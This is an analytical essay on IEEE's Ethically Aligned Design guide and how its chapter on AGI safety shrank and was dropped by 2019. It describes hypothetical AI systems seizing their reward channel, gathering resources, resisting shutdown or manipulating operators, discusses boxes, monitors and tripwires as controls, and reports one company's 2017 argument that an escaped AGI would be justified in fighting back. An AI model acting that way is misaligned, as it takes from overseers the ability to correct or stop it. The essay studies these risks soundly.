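# Whether IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design diluted attention to catastrophic AI risk

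## What Ethically Aligned Design was and what is disputed

Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) is a guide to the ethics of artificial intelligence that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published in three versions between December 2016 and March 2019. Volunteer committees wrote it for people who research, design and make AI systems, and most of it covers topics such as privacy, transparency, legal accountability and the effects of automation on work. The first two versions also included a chapter on the safety of AI at or beyond the human level, written by a committee whose chairs came from two organisations concerned with AI risk. The 2019 edition did not include that chapter. People who care about catastrophic AI risk can conclude from this history either that the guide got engineers to consider their concern or that it drew attention away from it by covering so many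 nearer problems.

### IEEE and its Global Initiative

IEEE is the largest technical professional body in the world, with over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries when version 1 came out. It publishes journals, runs conferences and sets technical standards through the IEEE Standards Association, which had more than 1,100 standards in force in early 2016. The best known is probably 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi.

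In April 2016 IEEE announced a Global Initiative on ethics in the design of autonomous systems, open to anyone. It was part of Industry Connections, a Standards Association programme where people develop ideas that may later become standards. In IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, Konstantinos Karachalios, the association's managing director, gave two reasons for the launch. One was to get past both fear of intelligent machines and uncritical admiration of them. The other was to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation while "diminishing fear in the process". Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* nevertheless included a chapter on machines that might escape human control, which is notable given that second aim.

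Alan Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the committee on general principles, described a very demanding timetable in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a blog post with the same title as the guide. Most meetings were by phone, with one gathering in The Hague at the end of August. Each committee drafted one section on one topic. Members could also propose standards projects to IEEE, which led to the P7000 series. The P marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a finished standard.

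| Version | Released | People involved, by the initiative's own count | Topic sections | Status of its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 13 December 2016 | over 100 | 8 | candidate recommendations |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | more than 250 | 13 | candidate recommendations |
| First Edition | 25 March 2019 | more than 1,000 | 11 | recommendations |

Other figures for the number of contributors seem to measure different things. Horizon's *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias*, a notice from a British research institute shortly before the 2019 release, put the number of professionals involved at more than 850. The thousands of experts mentioned in *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (2019), an article in IEEE's member magazine, The Institute, were people who had given feedback. Far fewer people drafted any one section.

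IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* was a voluntary guide. The disclaimers in version 1 (2016) describe it as "not a position, or policy statement, or formal report" and, in capitals, as not an IEEE standard. They add that committee members may not have reached final consensus on the content. For this reason, a proposal that the committees had put out for comment but not yet adopted is called a "candidate recommendation". A year later, IEEE attached a similar notice to version 2, attributing the recommendations to committee members rather than to itself.

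After a review, the initiative dropped the word "candidate" for the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The Standards Association's board of governors endorsed the edition and offered it to governments, businesses and the public for guidance, though its opening pages still carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The First Edition left out the chapter on advanced AI, "for timing reasons" according to the acknowledgements, so the board's endorsement never covered that chapter and its proposals never got beyond candidate status.

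### The terms of the dispute

*AI ethics* is work on harms and values in AI systems that people already use. It covers questions such as who may see personal data, whether a lending program treats some groups worse than others, who is responsible for a wrong decision, and what happens to jobs. *AI safety* is work on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. The two overlap in cases such as a driverless car that fails to brake.

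*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that performs about as well as people across intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* (or ASI, artificial superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Neither existed when the committees wrote. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction. It overlaps with AI safety, but a lot of safety research concerns ordinary failures in ordinary machines, and some routes to catastrophe, such as automated weapons escalating a war, don't require AGI.

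The people who worked on these subjects often did not know each other. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, reports on three workshops that brought them together, beginning in fall 2015. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, had attended an important AI-safety meeting that January and was struck by how few people there came from machine ethics, engineering ethics or the study of accidents in complex systems. The report lists IEEE among the organisations that were helping to build a community across these fields.

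It was new for an engineering document to include a chapter on AI risk. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, had recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates gave public warnings, and in January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a meeting for leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, remarked there that "a majority of AI researchers now express some concern about superintelligence", though this was his impression and not a survey result. Musk pledged $10 million for safety research. Tens of thousands of people signed or supported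 the two open letters that followed, one on beneficial AI and the other on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) also lists grants of $7.1 million to 37 research teams and citations of the letters in White House reports on AI. However, Wallach and colleagues also record that many AI researchers disliked seeing safety work grow out of fears about AGI, which they thought speculative and likely to frighten the public.

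### Two readings of the guide

Neither reading has a standard published statement. Both are arguments built from the record, and the people mentioned below have endorsed only what they wrote.

On the favourable reading, a broad ethics frame gave long-term risk a standing among engineers that its advocates could not have given it themselves. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chaired the committee behind the AGI chapter. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum describes MIRI as a research non-profit, founded in 2000, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. An engineer who opened version 1 for its advice on personal data would have found their chapter under the same IEEE cover, in the same format of issues and candidate recommendations. The acknowledgements thank MIRI and Cambridge's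 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in the same sentence as the main scholarly societies for AI. MIRI's newsletter of January 2017 listed the release as "big news" and mentioned that MIRI had helped to draft the section on AGI. CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019) names nine contributors to the First Edition from CSER's own staff and a sister centre. All this is good evidence that people who worried about catastrophe thought the guide worth their time, but much weaker evidence of what IEEE's other 400,000 members thought of it.

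The unfavourable reading starts from the same table of contents. Engineers have limited time, and those who meet dozens of issues in one document will tend to take up the ones that affect this year's product, such as data protection and biased algorithms, rather than superintelligence. On this account, placing the superintelligence chapter among the others made its subject look like one worry among many, to be dealt with after the urgent ones, and an initiative that set out to calm fears had little reason to correct that impression. The argument assumes that attention is scarce, so that more attention to privacy means less for catastrophic risk. It is much weaker if interest in one kind of harm leads people to take an interest in the other.

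### Three tests of dilution

Dilution here means a loss of attention to catastrophic risk. It is hard to determine years later how much attention readers gave the subject, but evidence survives in the space it got in the document, the wording around it, and what followed from it.

Page count is the easiest measure of attention. In version 1, the eight topic sections fill eighty pages, seven of them in the AGI chapter. The general principles also got seven pages and law got six, while personal data and autonomous weapons got twelve each. The AGI chapter's share is modest, but too large to suggest that the editors wanted to hide the topic. Page counts could show dilution only through a change between versions. Counting one chapter's pages also misses discussion of large-scale risk elsewhere in the guide, such as the weapons committee's warning that automation in weapons encourages rapid escalation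 of conflicts.

The executive summary of version 1 lists the chapter as "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The summary of version 2 adds the word "Alleged" before "Artificial General Intelligence" and puts the entry under "Future Technology Concerns", along with mixed reality and machines that respond to emotion. This looks like distancing, but the same summary also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of machines in general, so whoever chose the word may have objected to crediting machines with minds rather than to the risk.

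The standards projects that followed are the part of the initiative's work most likely to change how engineers do their jobs. The First Edition lists fourteen projects in the P7000 series and credits eight of them to particular EAD committees, including four to the committee on personal data but none to the AGI committee. The project closest to the AGI committee's subject is P7009, on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, for which the list names a sponsor, IEEE's Reliability Society, but no EAD committee. This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, but it has an innocent explanation. IEEE bases its standards on current scientific and technological knowledge, and in 2019 there was little settled practice for controlling an AGI that a standard could draw on.

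### Diluted compared with what?

All three tests describe what happened, but whether it amounts to dilution depends on what would have happened otherwise. Possible alternatives include a separate document on safety, no IEEE document at all, or an IEEE guide that never mentioned AGI.

EAD looks worst when compared with a separate safety document, which would have had no privacy chapter competing for attention. Such a document did appear a few weeks after version 1. The Future of Life Institute gathered about 160 people at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that its own staff and a number of top AI researchers had signed the principles, which included cautions about arms races. EAD therefore did not prevent a separate safety document, and people from the same two organisations contributed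 to both. IEEE never published a separate safety document of its own, and it is doubtful that it would have, given the initiative's stated purpose.

If IEEE had published nothing, advocates of long-term safety would still have had their grants, open letters and conferences, and IEEE's members would have heard about AGI from the press or not at all. Compared with that outcome, the guide diluted the concern only if it took something away from those existing channels, such as the hours that Bourgon, Mallah and their committee spent drafting. It did take up their time, but the loss looks small.

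Compared with an ethics guide that omits AGI, version 1 gave the subject more space, at seven pages. By that comparison, it could have done harm only if weak coverage is worse than none, for example because readers took the label "alleged" as a reason to stop thinking about the subject. The First Edition comes close to omitting AGI, with the AGI committee appearing only in the acknowledgements. Tech Monitor's article on its release covered all eight of the edition's general principles and did not mention AGI.

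A shift in the field's interests also complicates comparisons across the years. Bias and transparency in algorithms got little or no attention at the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, as Wallach and colleagues recall, but within about two years both had become central to the field. Any broad guide that IEEE revised between 2016 and 2019 would probably have given more room to those subjects, whoever sat on its committees. Some of the AGI chapter's lost share may therefore reflect this shift, which would also have affected a separate safety document.

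## What the chapter on general and superintelligent AI recommended

The AGI chapter begins with the claim that future AI systems could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that a good result is not guaranteed unless the AI community works for one. In version 1 of IEEE's guide, the committee chaired by Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah made candidate recommendations on four issues. The two technical issues are that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable and that safety is hard to add late. The other two concern the ethical problems researchers will face and the duties that come with such a powerful technology. Version 2 kept these subjects and added to them.

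### A wrong objective in a capable system

An objective function is a formula that scores outcomes, and much of machine learning is a search for behaviour that scores well. The formula is meant to represent what people want, but it rarely captures all of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on which the committee relied, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is scored on seeing no mess and can score perfectly by switching off its camera.

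The committee took three kinds of failure from that paper. A system may have an incentive to gain control of its reward channel, the signal that measures its performance. It may also meet conditions unlike those it learned in, which researchers call distributional shift. For example, a way of cleaning that is harmless in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. Finally, it may explore unsafely, trying dangerous actions as it learns, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

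These faults are ordinary in a weak robot, but the committee argued that they get worse as a system becomes more capable. It measured capability by how complex an objective the system can optimise, how independently it acts and how many domains it covers. It did not explain why the faults get worse, but the usual reasoning is that the written objective and the intended one agree for most ordinary behaviour and differ in unusual cases. A stronger optimiser searches more widely and selects whatever scores highest, so it is more likely to find behaviour that scores well only because the written objective is wrong, and results can get worse even if that objective hasn't changed.

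The committee then cited Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) on what very capable systems would do by default. Money, computing power and materials would help a system reach almost any long-term goal, such as proving theorems or running a factory, and being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. A system that can plan around these facts will tend to favour plans that gain resources and keep it running, even though nobody wrote either aim into its objective. Bostrom called these aims "convergent instrumental subgoals", instrumental because they serve another goal and convergent because very different goals lead to them. The committee added an exception for objectives that explicitly discourage such strategies.

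This argument provides most of the explanation for how a software fault could lead to catastrophe. It assumes a system that pursues a goal over time and can model its own situation. A program that labels a photograph and stops, for example, has no use for extra resources. The committee cited no observed case and attributed the argument to Bostrom and Omohundro.

Its advice to research teams was to put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow and to cultivate a "safety mindset". This adapts an idea from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who describes the habit of looking at any system and asking how someone could make it fail. The committee also set every AI team five goals:

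- contribute to research on concrete safety problems
- make systems whose reasoning human operators can understand
- build secure environments for testing systems that may be unsafe
- make systems fail gracefully when their inputs, abilities or surroundings change suddenly
- make systems corrigible.

A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down and modify it, or at least does not resist. The definition comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who also showed why the property is hard to achieve. If a system expects a score of 100 for carrying on and 0 if someone presses its off switch, it does better by blocking the switch. If the designer raises the score for shutdown to 200, the system does better by getting someone to press it. Soares and colleagues examined a compromise that adds just enough to the shutdown score (here 100) to make the two outcomes equal. The system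 then gains nothing by interfering with the switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch in working order. They concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements. The committee nevertheless listed "ensure that AI systems are corrigible" as a goal for every team, although how to do so was still an open research problem in 2016.

### Why safety is hard to add late

Some ways of building AI produce systems that are much easier to align with their operators' interests, and IEEE's committee thought a team would struggle to change its method late in a project. The committee used the brain as one illustration. Natural selection produced brains by hill-climbing, keeping each small change that helped, and the result is very hard to understand. Reworking a brain so that people could trust it with large resources and unchecked power would be "quite an engineering feat". AI that developers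 build by brute force might be just as hard to fix. The committee also imagined the opposite extreme, perfectly rational and understandable systems, and expected real systems to fall in between because developers combine deliberate design with automated trial and error.

The committee's other example came from the C programming language. A program has to know where a piece of text, or string, ends in memory. It can store the length in front of the text or put a marker at the end. C's designers chose a marker, a byte with the value zero, because it saved memory and made for elegant code. A C program that copies a string keeps going until it reaches the zero. If an attacker sends a string longer than the space the program set aside, the copy can run on into neighbouring memory, and carefully chosen extra characters may let the attacker take over the machine. The committee described this flaw,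 called a buffer overflow, as still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities. It argued that C's designers could perhaps have avoided the problem if they had thought about security as well as memory and elegance.

The analogy works well for its audience, though a stored length prevents an overflow only if the program checks it against the space available. It shows how a sensible early choice can cause problems for decades once other software depends on it. It is less useful for showing why advanced AI might be a special danger, and an engineer who remembered only the C example would think of AI risk as a severe form of technical debt. Programmers can patch buffer overflows one at a time, after the damage, and the faulty program does nothing to stop them. The worry about a system that resists correction is that nobody may get the chance to patch it.

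The committee therefore proposed a rule of thumb that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that they would not need their safety precautions if everything went according to plan. A system does not qualify if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because its designers have restricted its actions. The committee still wanted teams to use "boxes" (sealed-off environments), tripwires, monitors and limits on action, but as fail-safes rather than the first line of defence.

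### Review boards, openness and the common good

The non-technical half of IEEE's chapter deals with the people who build these systems. Researchers will have to judge whether a system could harm its users or the public, and possibly whether some AI systems have moral weight themselves. The committee warned that cognitive biases may make researchers too optimistic in these judgments. It recommended that organisations set up review boards, as medicine and other sciences do, and appealed to their self-interest by mentioning that boards could protect them from legal liability and reputational damage. Google DeepMind and Lucid AI already had such boards.

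The chapter recommended that a board consist of impartial experts from varied fields and follow a project from its inception. It also recommended that the organisation decide in advance which events will trigger a special review, such as a system dramatically outperforming expectations, improving itself rapidly, or failing to be corrigible. Setting these triggers in advance is the chapter's most practical proposal, because it makes a surprising result harder for a team to explain away. But the committee did not say what should follow a special review, and it gave the boards no power to stop a project.

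It also recommended designs that would turn out well "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is hard to reconcile with corrigibility, because the more completely a system accepts correction from its operators, the more its effects depend on who they are. The committee did not discuss this conflict, though a designer could try to reduce it by limiting which corrections a system accepts.

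The committee wanted researchers to discuss safety problems and share best practices across companies and countries. It also wanted institutions to let staff who worried that their lab was falling behind on safety tell the wider research community without fear of retribution. It thought the case for openness about other results was "not quite so clear-cut", since a group that builds very capable AI will hold something of great economic and political importance, and it advised weighing the risks of disclosure against the benefits.

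The chapter ends with a norm from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. The committee encouraged researchers to adopt it but proposed no way to check whether they had.

### What version 2 added

Version 1 barely explained its central terms. It referred to "future highly capable AI systems" and cited Bostrom for superintelligence instead of explaining the term itself. It also gave no dates or probabilities, so an engineer could not tell whether the committee meant the next decade or the next century. Version 2, a year later, added definitions and cited an expert forecast.

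The chapter also took up learning from human feedback, which bears directly on the problem of the wrong objective. People compare examples of a system's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score the system is trained to raise, so nobody has to write the formula by hand. This was new research in 2017, and developers have since used it widely to train chatbots. The original problem remains, because the predictions are still a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system may learn to please the judges without doing what they intended.

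The most important addition for the dispute about dilution is the claim that many safety problems already exist in current systems. Someone who thought AGI was a century away, or impossible, could now accept the recommendations. But a team could also fix the reward errors in this year's product and feel that it had dealt with the subject, although such fixes may do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. Version 2 also called on the field to "de-stigmatize" safety work, so the committee evidently believed that such work was hurting researchers' reputations. That fits the dislike of AGI-inspired safety work that Wendell Wallach and colleagues recorded among AI researchers.

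### How directly the chapter named catastrophe

The text of the chapter in IEEE's version 1 does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" appears once in its endnotes, in the title of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that includes an essay on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Extinction" and "existential" also seem to be absent from version 2's chapter. Version 1's strongest warnings are that unintended behaviour becomes "increasingly dangerous" and that small defects could have "a very large impact". The phrase "unprecedented levels of global prosperity" appears twice in seven pages.

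The committee's sources were blunter. *Superintelligence*, the work it cited most, has a chapter titled "Is the default outcome doom?". A careful reader could reach the same question from the committee's premises, since a system that gathers resources, resists shutdown and affects the world as much as the industrial revolution did could harm a whole society. But the committee did not state that conclusion, and an engineer skimming the recommendations could easily miss it.

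Version 2's use of the Asilomar Principles follows the same pattern. The committee quoted principles 14 and 15, on sharing the benefits and prosperity that AI brings, and 23, which restates Bostrom's common good norm. It did not quote principle 21, which calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The three it chose all suit a discussion of who should benefit from AI, which may explain the omission, but principle 21 would have suited the discussion of dangerous behaviour just as well.

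Judged by its wording, the chapter did dilute the concern, but it is less clear that the broad ethics document caused this. The committee's chairs came from organisations that talk openly about catastrophe. They may have chosen milder words to keep sceptical engineers reading, and they could have done the same in a separate document on safety.

AI developers now use stronger language in their own documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a framework for managing "catastrophic risks", and a footnote gives existential threats as an example of such risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists loss of control as a risk category alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and biological and other weapons.

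### What the main developers follow in 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now do several of the things the committee recommended, but the resemblance is poor evidence that they got the ideas from IEEE. METR, an AI evaluation group, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023. A shared background in AI-safety research explains the overlap at least as well. Dario Amodei, whose 2016 paper the committee relied on, is now Anthropic's chief executive, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) links to that paper as his early work on AI's risks.

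The closest match is with triggers that an organisation sets in advance. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. This is a more exact version of the committee's "rapid self-improvement". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies dangerous capability levels in advance, and the company's summary, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, describes checks for them throughout a model's lifecycle. OpenAI has had to act on such a threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model.

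Independent review is weaker than the committee wanted. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a risk report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, but they comment on a finished report and do not follow the project from the start. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. At Google DeepMind, outside parties take part "where required or appropriate". An independent assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin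 and found limited external accountability.

Anthropic's policies closely resemble the committee's advice on worried staff. The company accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, promises to protect those who make them from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, give outsiders some of the openness the committee hoped for, but they mainly assess Anthropic's own models and do not replace shared safety research.

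The recommendation that systems be "safe by design" has fared worst. For AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, Anthropic expects a convincing safety case to combine restrictions, monitoring, tests showing that a model cannot do irreversible damage, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive. Only the last concerns whether the system would be safe without precautions. The committee would have classed restrictions and monitoring as fail-safes, but Anthropic makes them part of the main argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 revision, made a similar complaint about OpenAI's approach. It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but called the proposed safeguards against them "quite concerning/inadequate".

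The common good principle still appears, mostly as a statement of purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This mission is close to the first half of Bostrom's norm, and outsiders would find it just as hard to check whether a company is following it.

Developers have also gone further than the chapter on pausing work, which the committee never recommended. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a commitment to pause development and deployment if safeguards were not ready in time. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful rivals set the pace, but it kept the freedom to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security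 measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

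## How the chapter lost space and was left out in 2019

The tables of contents in IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) give a rough measure of how much of each version dealt with AGI and superintelligence. The counts below cover the topic chapters but not the summaries, endnotes or member lists.

| Version | AGI chapter, pages | All chapters, pages | Share of pages | Share of chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
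| Version 1 (2016) | 7 | 80 | 8.8% | 1 of 8 |
| Version 2 (2017) | 10 | 244 | 4.1% | 1 of 13 |
| First Edition (2019) | 0 | 273 | 0% | 0 of 11 |

In version 1, the eight chapters fill pages 15 to 94, and the AGI chapter takes up pages 49 to 55, or 7 of the 80 pages (8.8%). In version 2, the AGI chapter takes up 10 of 244 pages (4.1%). The First Edition has no chapter from the AGI committee. IEEE's contents list shows its eleven chapters running from page 9 to page 281, a total of 273 pages.

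The chapter grew by three pages between the first two versions, but its share of the guide fell because the rest of the guide roughly tripled in length. IEEE added five chapters, on classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality, and affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion). The average chapter also grew from 10 pages to almost 19. The new chapters account for most of the fall. Even if the AGI chapter had grown as fast as the average one, the five additions would have cut its share to 5.4%.

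The AGI chapter's decline up to 2017 looks like a by-product of the guide taking on more subjects, and could have happened without anyone deciding to shrink the chapter. Even so, readers of version 2 had 234 pages of other topics to get through, compared with 73 a year earlier.

Some other subjects grew far more, such as law, which went from six pages in version 1 to 71 in the First Edition, over a quarter of the total. If IEEE had reprinted version 2's ten pages on AGI in 2019, they would have made up 3.5% of the chapters, so AGI's share would probably have kept falling.

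The loss is larger for catastrophic risk as a whole. The committee on autonomous weapons, which had warned about rapid escalation of conflicts, filled 12 pages of version 1. Its chapter and the AGI chapter together took up 19 of the 80 pages, almost a quarter. That share overstates the attention given to catastrophe, because many of the weapons pages concern accountability and professional codes. But the First Edition left out both chapters, which had dealt more directly with very large harms than any other part of the guide.

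### How the summary hedged the subject

Readers short of time are more likely to look at a summary than at the fourth chapter, so the summary's wording matters. In the summary of version 1, IEEE stated the central technical worry plainly, that unintended behaviour becomes "increasingly dangerous" as systems become more capable. In the *Executive Summary* for version 2, IEEE put "according to some theories" before the same claim and added "Alleged" to the chapter's title. The version 2 chapter itself kept the previous year's title, and the committee made the claim there without a hedge.

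Both hedges are factually defensible, since AGI and its dangers were still theoretical in 2017. "Alleged" may express doubt only about machine minds, but "according to some theories" applies to the danger itself. A sceptical engineer would conclude from it that accepting the committee's main premise was optional.

In other ways the second summary is blunter than the first. Version 1 introduced AGI with the prospect of great prosperity. A year later, IEEE dropped that prospect and opened with "considerable risk" from misuse or poor design. It added that dangerous behaviour would become hard to correct, and that people would probably be unable to align some AGI designs with human interests. Version 2's summary therefore gave readers a fuller account of the danger, but also more reason to doubt it.

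The summary's layout also changed. Version 1 listed the AGI chapter fourth of eight, between design methods and personal data. Version 2's summary moved it to a final group, "Future Technology Concerns", with autonomous weapons, affective computing and mixed reality. Despite its name, the group included technology already in use, since the entry on affective computing mentions synthetic emotions that companies had deployed. The grouping mattered, or at least helped predict which chapters would be left out. Of its four subjects, only affective computing has a chapter in the First Edition, while every topic chapter outside the group survived in some form.

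That pattern doesn't show that the grouping caused the omissions. The editors may have grouped the four chapters because they already thought them less settled than the rest, and the reviewers may later have come to the same view.

### From draft to recommendation

The guide went through two rounds of drafting and public comment before IEEE reviewed it for the First Edition. Each committee first wrote up a set of issues with candidate recommendations. IEEE published them in version 1 and invited anyone to email comments by 6 March 2017. It planned to post the comments by 10 April and have the committees consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, in June. IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments. It sought comments on version 2 in the same way and received more than 300 pages.

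The next step was supposed to be a vote on every candidate recommendation. IEEE announced in version 2 that it was forming an organising committee to set the voting criteria, with members from all the EAD committees and from the working groups on the P7000 standards projects. The criteria would be based on the guide's General Principles, and the vote would follow the Standards Association's consensus procedures. Candidates that passed would become recommendations.

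This arrangement did not favor the AGI chapter. Version 2 had five General Principles, on human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. A proposal on consent to data use fits several of these, while a proposal that a machine should not resist shutdown fits none closely. A voter could still argue for the shutdown proposal under well-being or accountability. The AGI committee would also have been one of thirteen chapter-writing committees on a body that included eleven standards groups, and it had started none of those groups.

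It is not clear whether the vote took place. IEEE's account of the First Edition describes "a vetting process" within the community but reports no votes or results. IEEE did change another part of the plan. In 2017 it thought the final guide would very likely be arranged by theme instead of by committee, but the First Edition kept chapters that mostly match the committees. This probably mattered for AGI, because a guide arranged by theme could have included some of the AGI committee's advice, such as making systems that operators can understand, under transparency. With one chapter per committee, leaving out a chapter that wasn't ready meant leaving out all its recommendations.

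According to IEEE, reviewers checked before publication whether the chapters were consistent with one another and with IEEE's policy statements, and whether each was mature enough. They also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral, and so credible, in areas where it might become active later.

### What readers of the drafts objected to

At least one reader of version 1 thought IEEE was paying too much attention to AGI. On 12 January 2017, during the comment period, the research team of Artificial General Intelligence Inc. posted a response on the blogging site Steemit. It is unclear whether the company also sent it to IEEE.

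The company argued that nobody had shown that AGI was anywhere close, and that IEEE was spreading "hype and fear" by treating it as a present danger. It also complained that the guide did not separate pure research from product development. In the company's view, a driverless car puts lives at risk and needs ethical oversight, but academic research on AGI does not, and rules written for products could slow or stop that research. The company wanted fewer limits on research and a case-by-case approach to everything else.

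The rest of the response is hard to reconcile with this. The company expected a true AGI to form its own goals and perhaps to resent serving humanity. Such a system could escape human control, and the company thought the system would then be justified in fighting back. As a remedy, the company proposed granting intelligent machines the rights of persons and measuring progress by the survival of intelligence, human or machine, rather than by human well-being alone.

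So the company accepted the committee's premise that a capable enough machine could escape control, but rejected its timing and remedy. By distinguishing research from products, the company also overlooked part of the committee's case. A research system that plans around its operators could be dangerous while still in the laboratory, which is why the committee wanted secure environments for testing. One post from a company with an interest in unrestricted research is weak evidence about engineers in general, but it does show that a hostile reader could find the AGI chapter conspicuous in a guide that mostly dealt with other things.

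A wide range of people and organizations commented on version 2. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* reproduces their comments with only font and spacing changed, and lists a little over seventy senders. Sixteen are groups of students from the University of Virginia. Others include Intel, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and GoodAI, a company that aims to build general AI. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and CSER are not on the list, perhaps because their people already sat on the committees.

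Some of the comments bear on the AGI chapter without naming it. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources executive, told IEEE that sustainability campaigns had shown fearmongering does not work, and asked for an end to imagery of robots taking over. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, wanted impartial outside checks because he had no faith in self-regulation, which he said had failed in industries such as banking, car making and drugs. He was commenting on the document as a whole, but his objection applies to the AGI committee's advice, which left organisations to set up their own review boards.

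Emil Vlad, a licensed engineer, sent eighteen detailed points on 30 January 2018. None of them mentions AGI or superintelligence, but they raise two of the chapter's problems, which Vlad had encountered in ordinary engineering. The first is that people may be unable to follow an AI's solutions, because they use AI on problems that are too hard for them. Vlad expected this to get worse as AI gets smarter. The second is how to stop a machine safely. Vlad pointed out that some aircraft systems cause accidents if they simply stop, so they need a reduced mode in which they keep working. A team following the AGI committee's advice on shutdown would have to deal with that problem too.

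Vlad disagreed with the committee on a more basic point. He wanted engineers to make AI as ethically neutral as possible, like a knife, and to leave responsibility with the user. The committee thought a very capable system was unlike a knife because it may resist shutdown whoever is using it. Vlad's comments suggest that a practising engineer could approach AI safety through familiar problems and still not accept the chapter's distinctive claim. A longer chapter or a separate document might have persuaded him, but his comments don't show which.

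### The three missing chapters

In the acknowledgements of the First Edition, IEEE thanked the committees on autonomous weapons, extended reality (formerly mixed reality) and AGI for chapters that it could not include "for timing reasons". IEEE said the chapters might appear in EAD or in other IEEE publications once they had been reviewed and accepted, so in March 2019 the AGI chapter had not finished review and IEEE had not promised to publish it.

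IEEE released the extended reality chapter as an addition to EAD on 19 May 2020, nearly fourteen months after the First Edition, according to the podcast Voices of VR. A later working group started from the chapter, and IEEE lists white papers by the group on the loss of anonymity in virtual worlds and on who owns a person's virtual clone.

An independent group working under the auspices of the IEEE Standards Association wrote a separate 2021 document on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. IEEE names that document as a forerunner in a white paper on AI in defence systems. It is uncertain whether the group used the EAD committee's draft. The white paper also cites EAD as foundational and dates it 2019, but the link leads to version 2, which still had the weapons chapter.

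It is uncertain whether IEEE ever published a later form of the AGI chapter. The extended reality chapter also missed the First Edition but led to further work at IEEE, so the route described in the acknowledgements was open.

### What the 2019 edition kept of long-term risk

The opening pages of the First Edition retain little of the AGI committee's concern. IEEE listed the warnings being raised at the time as harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, adverse economic effects, risks to critical infrastructure, and "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being". Readers already worried about superintelligence could find it in that last phrase, but others would more likely think of loneliness or inequality.

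The edition expanded the five General Principles to eight by adding data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness and competence. Three of the eight come near to safety:

- **Awareness of misuse** asks creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation.
- **Effectiveness** asks for evidence that a system is fit for its purpose.
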